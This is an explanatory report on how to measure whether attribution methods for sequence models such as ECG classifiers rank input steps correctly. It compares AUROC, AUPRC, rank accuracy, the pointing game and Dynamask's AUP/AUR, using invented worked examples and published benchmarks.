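# Measuring whether an explanation ranks the important input steps of a sequence model correctly

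## What it means to rank input steps by importance

A sequence model is a machine-learning model that makes a prediction from an ordered series of values, such as a heart recording, the readings of an engine sensor or the words of a review. Given an electrocardiogram (ECG), which tracks the heart's electrical activity over twelve channels, such a model can compute the probability that the patient has a certain disorder. If the model is a neural network, its weights contain the whole calculation, but a cardiologist cannot tell from them which part of the heartbeat produced the answer.

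An explanation method takes a trained model and one input, and gives each input step a relevance score, a number meant to reflect how much the step contributed to the prediction. An input step is one element of the sequence, which can be a time point, one channel at one time point, or a word. Sorting the steps by score gives a ranking that a user can follow to decide where to look first.

In *TIMING* (Jang, Kim and Yang, 2025), a time series with T time points and D channels is a T × D table x. The classifier F maps x to C class probabilities that add up to one. The explanation is a second T × D table, and its entry at (t, d) is the score of channel d at time t for the class with the highest probability. *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification* (Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues, 2022) introduces an artificial dataset with six channels of 500 time points,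 so the explanation of a single prediction contains 3,000 scores.

This literature mostly uses three kinds of network. A recurrent network reads the series one step at a time and keeps a running summary. A convolutional network slides small filters along the series to detect local shapes. A transformer compares every position with every other and weights them accordingly. Ismail, Gunady and colleagues (2020) found in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* that the type of network had more influence than the explanation method on how well the scores identified the informative steps.

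Some methods give each step a signed score, which is positive if the step pushed the model towards its prediction and negative if it pushed against it. Others give only magnitudes. Turbé and colleagues rank only the steps with positive scores, while Jang and colleagues rank by absolute value, so a step scored −.40 is left out of Turbé's ranking but may come first in Jang's.

### Where the scores come from

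*Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) presents Integrated Gradients, which scores step i as (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) times the average gradient ∂F/∂xᵢ along the straight line from an uninformative baseline input x′ to the actual input x. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) sets out the SHAP family, which credits each step with the change in expected output when it joins the steps already present, averaged over all possible orders of joining. Shapley Value Sampling estimates such an average from a limited number of random orders, adding the steps one by one to a baseline and recording each change in the output (*Shapley Value Sampling*, documentation for the Captum software library).

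These methods can disagree even on a simple function. Sundararajan and colleagues take F = min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of zero for both inputs and actual values of 1 and 3. Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit because x₁ is smaller than x₂ along the straight line from the baseline to the actual values. A Shapley calculation switches the inputs from baseline to actual value one at a time. Whichever input is switched second raises the minimum from 0 to 1, so averaging over the two orders gives each input one half. Integrated Gradients therefore ranks x₁ first, while the Shapley calculation ranks the inputs equally.

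The gap is wider on real networks. Turbé and colleagues ran four methods on one transformer and one patient's ECG and got four visibly different maps. The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a comparison by Krishna and colleagues of six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated orders. Sarpong and Commey think the question of which method is correct is usually ill-posed, because each method defines importance through its own assumptions. That seems right, but a test can still proceed if it fixes one meaning of importance beforehand, such as how far the output falls when a step loses its information.

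### Order and size

Turbé and colleagues distinguish two goals for the scores. Relevance identification means ranking the steps in the right order of importance. Relevance attribution means giving each step a score proportional to its actual share in the prediction. Scores that achieve attribution also achieve identification, since proportional scores fall in the right order, but scores can rank the steps correctly without being proportional.

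In their example, a prediction has a total score of 1. A step with a relevance of 0.1 might not account for 10% of that prediction, but it should matter more than a step with 0.05. Their results supported this caution. When they compared the share of relevance in the corrupted steps with the share of the output lost, none of the six methods they tried followed the line that proportional scores would produce.

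The scores from a method like Integrated Gradients add up exactly to the difference between the model's output at the input and its output at the baseline. This property, called completeness, constrains only the sum, so the method can still give high scores to the wrong steps.

In an invented example, a model reads ten steps, and we corrupt a step by replacing its value with one meant to be uninformative. Corrupting step 3 lowers the model's output by 50% of its original value, step 4 by 30% and step 7 by 10%. Corrupting any of the other seven has no effect, and the drops add up when we corrupt several steps. If the original output is 0.80, corrupting step 3 lowers it to 0.40, corrupting steps 3 and 4 lowers it to 0.16, and corrupting steps 3, 4 and 7 lowers it to 0.08. Three explanations, A, B and C, score the steps as follows.

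| Step | Fall in output | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 50% | .40 | .22 | .40 |
| 4 | 30% | .30 | .21 | .15 |
| 7 | 10% | .15 | .20 | .08 |
| 8 | 0 | .08 | .19 | .30 |
| 1 | 0 | .07 | .18 | .07 |
| 2, 5, 6, 9, 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A and B rank the steps identically: 3, 4, 7, 8, 1. Both put the three steps that matter on top and in the right order, so they should score the same on a test of identification. They differ a good deal as attributions. Step 3 matters five times as much as step 7, but the ratio is about 2.7 in A and 1.1 in B, which makes B close to useless for judging how much more step 3 counted. Both also assign some importance to steps 8 and 1, which had no effect. The order of those two can't be wrong, because steps without effect have no right order among themselves.

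C uses the same five numbers as A but assigns the second largest to step 8. Its ranking is 3, 8, 4, 7, 1, and a sound test should penalize it. C's ratio of step 3 to step 7 (.40 to .08) happens to be exactly right, so a ranking can be wrong even when the ratio between two of its steps is correct.

Unlike in most networks, the drops in this example add up. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) describe, without endorsing it, one assumption behind heat-map explanations, which is that different parts of the input contribute independently. If steps 3 and 4 carried the same signal and the model needed only one of them, corrupting either alone would change nothing, while corrupting both would change a lot. The single-step drops could then no longer be used to rank the steps.

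### Why a convincing picture is not enough

The "fall in output" column settles which explanation is right in the example because the example stipulates it. Nobody has an agreed column of that kind for a working network, and it is tempting to put human judgement in its place. Jacovi and Goldberg's distinction explains why that goes wrong. An explanation is faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. For a ranking, faithfulness asks whether the order matches what the model used, and plausibility whether it matches what a person expects. (Other authors write "correctness" or "fidelity" for faithfulness.)

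Turbé and colleagues' ECG study is a good example of how plausibility and faithfulness can be hard to tell apart. Their networks learned to detect right bundle branch block, a fault in the heart's electrical conduction. The Shapley Value Sampling map marked a compact stretch of the signal that cardiologists use for the diagnosis. This agreement is encouraging, but on its own it is evidence only of plausibility. If the network had relied on some quirk of the recordings, a faithful map would have marked the quirk and looked worse to a cardiologist. The same map indicated that the model relied almost entirely on one lead, although doctors also use criteria on other leads. A hospital would want to know that, but it would need some other reason to trust the map before believing it.

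Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by looking at it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Checking whether users perform better with the explanation does not help either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, although the highlights have nothing to do with the words the model used.

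Experiments on image models show that judging an explanation by eye can be misleading. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced the learned weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the explanations. One popular method, Guided Backpropagation, gave practically the same maps throughout, so its maps could not have depended on what the model had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no trained model. Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after many layers were randomised, and the ranking by absolute score stayed similar to the original. But the signed ranking lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were random, a change that could not be seen from the bird's outline.

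A time series has no recognizable object, like a bird in a photo, that viewers can check an explanation against. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, gave 200 people artificial time series with highlighted regions and asked them to predict the decisions of a simulated classifier. The highlights overlapped the region that decided the classification by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the group. Predictions were worse at 70% and 55% than at 100%, but the comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Some participants who predicted well also described the wrong pattern when asked what the classifier used. People's performance with an explanation is therefore a crude way to tell a correct ranking from a slightly wrong one.

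The 2026 thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* still treats faithfulness as something researchers cannot observe directly and can assess only through proxies, each with its own assumptions.

### Two routes to a test

There are two main proxies for whether a ranking is correct. The first compares the scores with a known answer. The experimenter generates the data, decides which steps carry the evidence, and records them in a ground-truth mask, a list of zeros and ones. In the ten-step example, the mask has ones at steps 3, 4 and 7. Python packages such as *xaitimesynth* (2026) now produce the series and the masks.

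A mask records where the experimenter put the evidence, which may not be where the trained model found it. Ismail and colleagues note that a model may not need all the informative steps, and Jang and colleagues note that it is not guaranteed to use the intended ones. A mask of zeros and ones also doesn't rank the informative steps against each other. If steps 3 and 7 are both informative, an explanation gets the same score whichever it ranks higher.

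In the other route, the experimenter corrupts the steps in the order of their scores and records how far the output falls. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) states the assumption that destroying information at important time points should change the prediction, while disturbing irrelevant ones should barely affect it. This works on real data and needs no mask. Turbé and colleagues' two summary scores, AUCS̃top and F1S̃, use this approach. Both start from the score drop, which is the fall in output divided by the original output. AUCS̃top is the area under the curve of the score drop against the share of steps corrupted, starting with the highest-ranked. F1S̃ combines that area with one minus the area under the matching curve that starts with the lowest-ranked. Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017, however, that the output in a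 removal test might fall only because nothing like the altered input appeared in the training data. Baer and colleagues observe that the two routes can rate the same explanation differently.

Precision and recall compare the k highest-ranked steps with a mask. Precision is the share of these steps that are informative according to the mask, and recall is the share of all informative steps that are among them. With k = 2, A and B select steps 3 and 4, for a precision of 1 and a recall of 2/3. C selects steps 3 and 8, for a precision of 1/2 and a recall of 1/3. With k = 4, all three explanations select steps 3, 4, 7 and 8, so each has a precision of 3/4 and a recall of 1.

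Since the conclusion depends so much on the cut-off, researchers usually compute a measure at many cut-offs, plot the results as a curve and report the area under it. If the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1, that area is the average height of the curve. Removal tests also use the area under a curve, with the fall in output plotted against the share of corrupted steps.

If the cut-off is a number of steps from the top, only their order matters, so A and B always come out equal. Ismail and colleagues instead take steps from the top until they cover a set percentage of the total relevance, so the sizes of the scores also affect the result. To cover about 80%, A needs three steps (.85 in total) and has a precision of 1. B has the same ranking but needs four steps (.82), so its precision drops to 3/4.

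## Scoring a ranking against steps known to matter

Scoring a ranking against a ground-truth mask assumes that the mask is correct, meaning that the steps it marks with a one are exactly the steps the model uses. Whether this holds depends on how the experimenter made the mask. *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) treats the scoring as a retrieval problem, much like judging a search engine. A good ranking puts the steps the model uses above the irrelevant ones.

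In the ten-step example, the true steps are 3, 4 and 7. Explanations A and B rank all three above the other steps, while C ranks the irrelevant step 8 between steps 3 and 4. The figures for these explanations and the other invented rankings below were calculated for this report using the published formulas, not taken from any paper.

### The share of correctly ordered pairs

As a cut-off moves down the ranking one step at a time, each position gives a recall and a false positive rate, which is the share of all irrelevant steps that rank above the cut-off. Plotting recall against the false positive rate gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, and the area under it is the AUROC.

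For C, the first step in the ranking is true, so recall rises to 1/3 while the false positive rate stays at 0. Step 8 is false and raises the false positive rate to 1/7. Steps 4 and 7 are true and raise recall to 2/3 and then to 1. The area under the curve is therefore 1/3 × 1/7 + 1 × 6/7 = 19/21, or about .905.

Counting pairs is an easier way to get the same number. *The Representation of Meaningful Precision, and Accuracy* (2024) gives the standard interpretation of the AUROC as the probability that a positive item ranks above a negative one. Three true and seven irrelevant steps form 21 pairs. C gets 19 right and two wrong, because it ranks step 8 ahead of both step 4 and step 7, so it scores 19/21, or about 0.90. A and B get all 21 right and score 1.

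The sizes of the scores don't affect the AUROC. A guidance paper, *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (2024), gives the example of a cancer-risk model. Dividing all its probabilities by 100 would leave the AUROC unchanged, although doctors relying on the model would then advise against surgery for women at extremely high risk. This insensitivity to size is a serious limitation in medical decisions, but it is what we want when testing whether an explanation identifies the relevant steps.

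### Precision on the way down

Average precision also starts at the top of the ranking. It takes the precision up to each rank where a true step appears and averages these values over the true steps. C has true steps at ranks 1, 3 and 4, with precisions of 1, 2/3 and 3/4, so its average precision is .806. A and B have a precision of 1 at all three true steps, so they score 1 again.

The AUPRC is the area under the curve of precision against recall, and average precision is one way to compute it. *VAE-Inf* (2026), a paper on classification with rare positives, uses average precision. Baer and colleagues use the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring points on the curve with straight lines. Applied to all of C's points, starting from a recall of 0 and a precision of 1, this rule gives .764 rather than .806. Two papers can therefore report different AUPRCs for the same ranking, so readers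 should check how each was computed before comparing them.

McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derived a pair of formulas that show how the two areas are related. Both start from the false positive rate at the position of each true step. For C these rates are 0 at step 3 and 1/7 at steps 4 and 7. One minus their average is the AUROC:

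1 − (0 + 1/7 + 1/7)/3 = 19/21.

The AUPRC formula divides each rate by the share of all steps ranked at or above that position, then multiplies by the overall share of irrelevant steps. Step 4 is third of ten, so its term is 1/7 ÷ 3/10 × 7/10 = 1/3. Step 7 is fourth, so its term is 1/7 ÷ 4/10 × 7/10 = 1/4. The AUPRC is one minus the average of 0, 1/3 and 1/4, which is .806, the same as the average precision.

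The divisor is small near the top of the ranking, so a mistake there lowers the score more. McDermott and colleagues proved that swapping a neighbouring pair that is in the wrong order raises the AUROC by the same amount wherever the pair sits, but raises the AUPRC more when the pair is higher up. A ranking of ten steps with the true ones at ranks 2, 3 and 5 has an AUROC of .810 and an average precision of .589.

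| Correction | AUROC | Average precision |
|---|---|---|
| None | .810 | .589 |
| Swap ranks 1 and 2 | .857 | .756 |
| Swap ranks 4 and 5 | .857 | .639 |

Either swap repairs one pair out of 21. The swap at the top is worth more than three times as much in average precision.

### Looking only at the top

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020) developed a simpler score, relevance rank accuracy, in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*. They designed it for image models that answer questions about objects. If the question is what material a small cyan sphere has, the mask covers the sphere's pixels. For a mask of K pixels, the score is the fraction of the K pixels with the highest relevance that are in the mask. With K = 3, the top three steps in A and B are all true steps, so both score 1. The top three in C are steps 3, 8 and 4, two of which are true, so C scores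 2/3.

Precision and recall are equal because the number of selected steps equals the number of true ones, and nobody has to choose a cut-off. However, the score ignores the order of the steps within each side of the cut-off. C would still score 2/3 if step 8 came first, or if step 7 came last of the ten.

The pointing game checks only whether the highest-ranked step is a true one. *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Bargal and colleagues, 2016) introduced it for images. Given an image and a category such as "elephant", the game takes the point where the explanation is highest and counts a hit if that point falls on an elephant. A method's score is its share of hits over many images. A, B and C all rank step 3 first, so all three pass, and the test misses C's mistake.

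A hit can also be easy to get. Zhang and colleagues included a baseline that always chose the centre of the image, and it hit the right object in 69.5% of cases on one of their two photo collections. They therefore also reported results on a harder subset, in which the object covered less than a quarter of the image and at least one other category was present. The centre baseline's hit rate fell to 42.6% on that subset. In a time series, a random guess hits with a probability equal to the share of true steps, which is 30% in the ten-step example. A fixed guess can do much better if the pattern always occurs at the same time, so it helps to place the pattern at random, as Baer and colleagues do.

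Zhang and colleagues also allowed a margin of 15 pixels around each object, because some of the methods produced very coarse maps. A margin of a few time points would be reasonable for methods that smooth their scores over time, though it makes chance hits more likely.

Both scores come from work on images, where each pixel has three colour values but only one mask entry, so the experimenter has to merge each pixel's three relevance values before ranking the pixels. The same applies to a series with several channels if the mask marks only time points. Suppose one time point has relevance values of .5 and −.4 on its two channels, and another has .2 and .2. Adding the channels ranks the second time point higher (.4 against .1), while taking the maximum ranks the first higher (.5 against .2). Arras and colleagues found no consensus on how to merge, so they tried ten ways and reported the best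 one for each explanation method and score. Zhang and colleagues noted that two of their methods did worse with the mean than with the maximum, so a difference between two methods can come partly from the merging.

### When few steps matter

In the ten-step example, 30% of the steps are known to matter, but the share can be far smaller in a real series. The scores behave very differently when it is.

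A random order has an expected AUROC of .5 however rare the true steps are, since it is equally likely to put any true step above or below any irrelevant one. *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* (Saito and Rehmsmeier, 2015) gives the random baseline for the AUPRC as the share of items that are true. If one item in eleven is true, the baseline is .09.

The choice of metric matters most when an explanation scores well on one metric and badly on another. Take an invented series with 3,000 steps, of which three are true, and an explanation that ranks 30 irrelevant steps first and the three true ones straight after. Its AUROC is .990, because only 30 of the 2,997 irrelevant steps rank above each true step. Its average precision is .062, its rank accuracy is 0, and it fails the pointing game. A user who checked the top 30 steps would find no true ones, but the explanation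 is still far better than a random order, which would usually put the true steps many hundreds of places further down. The scores differ because AUROC compares true and irrelevant steps across the whole ranking, while the other three metrics depend mainly on which steps are near the top.

The moving baseline makes it hard to compare AUPRCs between datasets. Baer and colleagues needed such a comparison, because their artificial patterns covered 30 of 150 time points in some series and 60 in others. They normalised the score as

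AUC-PR′ = (AUC-PR − prevalence) / (1 − prevalence),

where prevalence is the share of true steps. A value of 1 means a perfect ranking, 0 means the random baseline, and a negative value means worse than random. An AUPRC of .60 becomes .50 if the pattern covers 20% of the series, but only .33 if it covers 40%. C's average precision of .806 becomes .722.

This baseline is only approximate, though, and it is too low for short series. If n is the number of steps, the exact expected average precision of a random order is q + (1 − q)Hₙ/n, where q = (P − 1)/(n − 1) and Hₙ is the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n. For 3 true steps out of 10, this gives .45 rather than .30, so a random order would get a normalised score of about .21 on average. For Baer and colleagues' 150 time points, 30 of them true, it gives .225 rather than .20, a negligible error. For an input of a dozen words, it is better to shuffle the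 scores many times and use the average result as the baseline.

### Is AUPRC the better score when true steps are rare?

Many researchers prefer AUPRC to AUROC when true items are rare, partly because of simulations by Saito and Rehmsmeier. They drew artificial scores for 1,000 true items and either 1,000 or 10,000 false ones, at several levels of quality. The ROC curves looked the same in both cases. For one of the weaker classifiers, however, the cut-off that included half of the true items also included 160 false items in the balanced data and 1,600 in the imbalanced data, so precision fell from about 75% to about 25%. Another classifier had the same AUROC, .8, but ranked more true items at the very top, which visibly improved the start of its ROC curve and raised its AUPRC.

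They then tested five programs that look for the genes of microRNAs, which are short regulatory RNA molecules. One test set had 111 true genes and 13,444 false candidates.

| Program | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | .886 | .054 |
| MiRFinder | .772 | .106 |
| Random order | .500 | .008 |

The program with the higher AUROC has the lower AUPRC. The AUPRCs also show that most of the candidates a user would see from either program are false, which a reader could easily miss from an AUROC of .886.

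McDermott and colleagues dispute the general conclusion. Their formulas imply that the two areas differ in how much weight they give to mistakes near the top of the ranking. Whether those mistakes matter more depends on how people will use the ranking, not on how rare the positives are. If missing a case is very harmful, as in an early cancer screening, the mistakes that matter are true cases ranked far down the list, and AUPRC gives those the least weight. They also reject the common complaint that AUROC values look too high when positives are rare, because comparing two methods only requires that the better one score higher.

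They found 424 papers that claim AUPRC is better for imbalanced data. Of these, 167 gave no citation, and another 135 cited only papers that do not make the claim. They also worry about fairness, and simulated two groups of people in which 5% of one group and 1% of the other had a positive label. Selecting models by AUPRC mostly helped the group with more positives, and under one selection procedure it made the ranking of the other group worse. The effect was mild on four real datasets, and mixed where the groups had similar rates of positive labels. If an experimenter pooled the steps of many series into one ranking, AUPRC might similarly favour series with long patterns. But the theorem behind this result assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities for one group, which relevance scores are not, so the result is only a reason for caution.

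Papers continue to disagree over AUROC and AUPRC. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* agrees with McDermott and colleagues that there are no grounds for calling AUROC misleading. *Evaluating link prediction* (2025), a study of methods that predict missing connections in networks, instead recommends AUPRC or "precision at P", which equals rank accuracy if P is the number of true items. It found that AUROC and AUPRC often ranked the methods differently when there were ten false links for every true one. *Local data augmentation for imbalanced binary classification* (2026) rejects both measures because it needs to keep the share of false detections under a fixed limit, which neither measure enforces.

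Knowing how people will use the ranking settles much of this dispute. McDermott and colleagues themselves recommend AUPRC for information retrieval where false positives are a serious problem, and AUROC where nobody knows yet which mistakes will matter. A cardiologist who will look at only the 20 highest-ranked of 3,000 steps is doing retrieval. AUPRC or average precision suits that use better because the cardiologist stops reading early, and this would be true even if half the steps were important. AUROC is the right metric for a claim that a method orders the whole series well. Reporting both takes almost no extra work, and if they give conflicting results, the mistakes are probably concentrated in one part of the ranking.

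### Tied scores

A, B and C each give five steps a score of zero. These ties are harmless because all five steps are irrelevant. Suppose an explanation D gives step 3 a score of 1 and every other step 0. Two true steps are then tied with seven irrelevant ones, and the result depends on how the software handles ties.

If the true steps come first within the tie, D's AUROC is 1. If they come last, which is the pessimistic choice, it is 7/21, or .333. The neutral choice counts each tied pair as half right, which gives 14/21, or .667. Saito and Rehmsmeier report that plotting tools normally use either the neutral or the pessimistic choice, so one tool could give D an AUROC of .667 and another .333.

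For the precision-recall curve, Baer and colleagues use every distinct score as a threshold, so that tied steps enter together. This is sensible, but it leaves a gap in the curve. D's curve has one point at a recall of 1/3 with a precision of 1, and the next at a recall of 1 with a precision of .3. The area now depends on how one fills the gap:

| Method | D | All ten steps tied |
|---|---|---|
| Average precision | .533 | .300 |
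| Saito and Rehmsmeier's curve | .614 | .300 |
| Straight line | .767 | .650 |

Saito and Rehmsmeier warn against straight lines here, because precision does not fall in a straight line as recall grows. Their formula assumes that true and irrelevant steps enter from the tie at a constant ratio. If the cut-off before the gap has TP₁ true and FP₁ irrelevant steps above it, and the one after has TP₂ and FP₂, then after x more true steps the precision is

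(TP₁ + x) / (TP₁ + x + FP₁ + x(FP₂ − FP₁)/(TP₂ − TP₁)).

The last column of the table shows the extreme case, an explanation that gives every step the same score. It doesn't rank the steps, so it should get the random baseline of .30. But if the curve starts at a precision of 1, the trapezoidal rule gives it .65, which is more than many real rankings would get.

Rank accuracy has no rule for ties either, because Arras and colleagues' definition requires the top K scores to be strictly decreasing. D needs two more steps to fill its top three and has nine equal candidates, so its rank accuracy could be 1/3, 2/3 or 1. In their simulations, Saito and Rehmsmeier ranked tied items in the order they were stored, which for a time series would put the earliest steps first. D would then select steps 3, 1 and 2 and score 1/3. If the true steps had been 1, 2 and 3, the same rule would have given D a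 perfect score, even though it had not ranked steps 1 and 2 above the other tied steps. Breaking ties at random and averaging over several runs avoids favouring early steps.

Large ties occur in practice because some explanation methods are designed to push scores towards 0 and 1. One of these methods is also the source of two metrics that people often mistake for ranking measures.

### AUP and AUR also depend on the sizes

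*Explaining Time Series Predictions with Dynamic Masks* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2021) introduced Dynamask, which learns a number between 0 and 1 for every input step. It learns these numbers by altering the steps with low numbers and checking that the prediction stays about the same. Training clips the numbers to this range and pushes them towards 0 or 1.

One way to evaluate a ranking is to select all steps with a score of at least a threshold τ and compute the precision and recall of the selection. Varying τ from 0 to 1 gives a curve for each. The area under the precision curve is the AUP, and the area under the recall curve is the AUR. The horizontal axis of both curves is the score threshold, not the recall, as in AUPRC, or the number of selected steps.

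The AUR is the mean score of the true steps, because a true step with a score of .40 is selected at every threshold up to .40 and so adds .40 to the total before averaging. This gives (.40 + .30 + .15)/3 = .283 for A and (.22 + .21 + .20)/3 = .210 for B. A looks better even though both rank the steps in the same order.

However, Crabbé and van der Schaar first rescale the scores of other methods, subtracting the smallest score and then dividing by the largest, so that every explanation's highest score is 1. The smallest score in A, B and C is already 0, so only the division changes them. It raises A's AUR to .708 and B's to .955, so B now looks better.

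| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 1 | 1 | .905 |
| Average precision | 1 | 1 | .806 |
| Rank accuracy | 1 | 1 | .667 |
| Pointing game | hit | hit | hit |
| AUR, raw scores | .283 | .210 | .210 |
| AUR, divided by maximum | .708 | .955 | .525 |
| AUP, divided by maximum | .924 | .661 | .678 |

The last three rows are hard to defend as measures of order. On raw scores, B has the same AUR as C, which has a mistake in its ranking. After the division, A has a higher AUP than B and B has a higher AUR than A, although they rank the steps identically. C also has a higher AUP than B, because B's irrelevant steps 8 and 1 score nearly as high as its relevant ones, so they stay selected over most of the threshold range and lower the precision.

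Subtracting the minimum causes a further problem for methods with signed scores. Suppose A gave the irrelevant step 2 a score of −.10 instead of 0. Every other step's score would then rise by .10 before the division. The AUR would rise from .708 to .767, even though the true steps' original scores are unchanged and they still rank first, second and third.

These effects are relevant to the experiments in the Dynamask paper. In two of them, the model was a known formula instead of a trained network. Its input had 50 features at 50 time points, and its output at each salient time was the sum of the squares of the salient features. All five explanation methods had an AUP of .99 or 1.00. Dynamask had an AUR of .58 and .68 in the two experiments, while the other four methods scored between .14 and .16. Crabbé and van der Schaar conclude that Dynamask identifies a significantly higher portion of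 the salient inputs.

With a baseline of zeros, Integrated Gradients gives each salient input its squared value and every other input zero, so both the ranking and the attribution are perfect. Its AUR is low because a few squares are very large and most are small. Among a hundred random draws from a normal distribution, the average square is roughly a seventh of the largest, or about .14 of it. So if around a hundred of the 2,500 inputs were salient, an AUR of .14 is about what a flawless explanation would get. Dynamask probably scores higher because it pushes values towards 1, which may make a map easier to read but does not improve the ranking.

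A third experiment used a trained recurrent network and allows a direct comparison, because Crabbé and van der Schaar also reported the ranking scores.

| Method | AUP | AUR | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamask | .88 | .70 | .93 | .85 |
| Integrated Gradients | .56 | .78 | .91 | .79 |

Dynamask scores higher here on both ranking measures, but only by .02 in AUROC and .06 in AUPRC, compared with .32 in AUP. Crabbé and van der Schaar attribute the low AUP of Integrated Gradients to its marking too many inputs as salient. 87% of its rescaled scores were above .5, though only a third of the inputs mattered. The rescaling could easily have caused this, because a few large negative scores would be enough to lift all the neutral inputs above .5.

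AUP and AUR reflect how clearly an explanation separates true from irrelevant steps on its own scale, which might matter to someone who reads a heat map by colour. But a higher AUP or AUR is not evidence that one method ranks the steps better than another unless its AUROC or AUPRC is also higher.

### What current software computes

The Python package *xaitimesynth*, from March 2026, includes eight scores now in use for time series with a known mask, but not AUP or AUR. AUROC, AUPRC, relevance rank accuracy and the pointing game depend only on the order of the steps. The package can normalise AUROC and AUPRC for the share of true steps, though AUROC hardly needs it because its random baseline is always .5.

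The other four measures depend on the sizes of the scores. Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls on true steps. Normalised attribution correspondence, which comes from eye-tracking research, is the average score of the true steps, measured in standard deviations from the mean of all the scores. It is 1.35 for A and 1.09 for B, so, much like the AUR, it gives different values for two identical rankings. Mean absolute error and mean squared error compare each score with the zero or one in the mask. B and C have the same mean absolute error, .274, although only one of them has the steps in the right order.

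The Quantus package offers similar scores but mainly targets images, and Time Interpret combines them with removal tests for time series. Neither package generates artificial series, so users must supply their own masks.

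## Where the known answers come from

A ground-truth mask should show which steps a trained model uses, but experimenters nearly always build it from what they know about the data. They may have inserted the signal into the series themselves or generated the series with a simulator whose rules they know. In text, they can add a word that gives away the label, and in medicine, they can ask experts to mark the relevant steps.

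### From planted signals to expert labels

For time series, the usual approach is to generate background noise and add a class-dependent pattern to some of the steps. If nothing else differs between the classes, only the steps with the pattern contain information about the class. A high AUROC then shows that the explanation ranks informative steps first, although the model may not have used all of them. A low AUROC may mean that the explanation is wrong, or that it correctly shows that the model did not use most of the steps with the pattern.

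A simulator can also change which inputs matter over time. Suppose a simulated patient's alarm depends on heart rate during sleep and on blood pressure otherwise. The simulator records when the patient is asleep, so the mask can switch channels at the right moments and test whether the explanation switches too. A network trained on these data might use a different rule that gives nearly the same answers. This problem disappears if the known rule is itself the model, as in the two Dynamask experiments that explained a sum of squares. The mask is then exact, but success on a simple formula is weak evidence that an explanation method will work on trained networks.

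Realistic reviews are hard to generate from noise, so experimenters plant a shortcut in real text. They might insert a made-up word into every positive training review and no negative one. A model trained on these reviews will probably learn to rely on the word, and experimenters can easily check this by inserting it into negative reviews and counting how often the prediction flips. If it nearly always flips, the word belongs at the top of the ranking. An explanation method that ranks it there can find one decisive word, but the test doesn't show whether the method orders the other words correctly or works on ordinary reviews where the evidence is spread over many words.

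Expert annotation is the weakest basis for a mask. Turbé and colleagues criticise early evaluations for assuming that a network uses the same features as an expert. Their own ECG network relied almost entirely on one lead, so an explanation that correctly left out the others would score lower against a mask covering every lead that cardiologists consult. A high score against an expert mask therefore shows only that an explanation is plausible.

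### The 2020 benchmark

Ismail and colleagues chose which inputs would be informative in synthetic series with 50 channels and 50 time points, or 2,500 inputs per sample. In most designs, they added 1 to the informative inputs for one class and subtracted 1 for the other. They combined ten arrangements of the informative inputs with seven kinds of background to make 70 datasets. The backgrounds included independent Gaussian noise, sine waves and autoregressive series, in which each value depends on earlier ones.

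In some arrangements the informative inputs form a box in the middle of the series, and in others the box moves from sample to sample. A normal box covers more than 35% of the inputs, and a small box covers less than 10%. Other arrangements mimic rare anomalies, with under 5% of the inputs informative, either in a short time window or in a few channels. In two more arrangements, the class depends on the position of the shifted inputs rather than the direction of the shift.

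The experiments used four types of trained network: a standard recurrent network (LSTM), a variant that can attend to inputs from different time points, a temporal convolutional network and a transformer. Ten explanation methods, including Integrated Gradients and Shapley Value Sampling, were applied to these networks, along with a control that shuffled the scores. The main results cover only networks with an accuracy above 95%.

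The methods usually found the right time points but not the right channels. If a time point contained any evidence, nearly all 50 channels at that point tended to get high scores, whatever their values. No method was clearly better than the others, and many results were close to those of the shuffled scores. The table gives some results for the temporal convolutional network. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, and Deep SHAP is a fast approximation of Shapley values. The accuracy area is the area under the curve of the network's accuracy as more of the top-scored inputs are masked, so a lower value means that accuracy falls faster.

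| Method | Middle box, AUPRC | Middle box, accuracy area | Moving box, AUPRC | Moving box, accuracy area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | .331 | 64.90 | .225 | 95.35 |
| SmoothGrad | .294 | 64.00 | .241 | 92.90 |
| Deep SHAP | .344 | 68.30 | .288 | 94.05 |
| Gradient, rescaled | .399 | 62.20 | .335 | 84.00 |

These AUPRCs are low. If the table refers to the normal boxes, over 35% of the inputs are informative, so a random selection would have a precision of more than .35. The comparison is only rough because Ismail and colleagues weight precision and recall by the relevance scores and set their cut-offs by share of total relevance. Their AUP and AUR therefore also differ from the threshold-based areas in the Dynamask paper.

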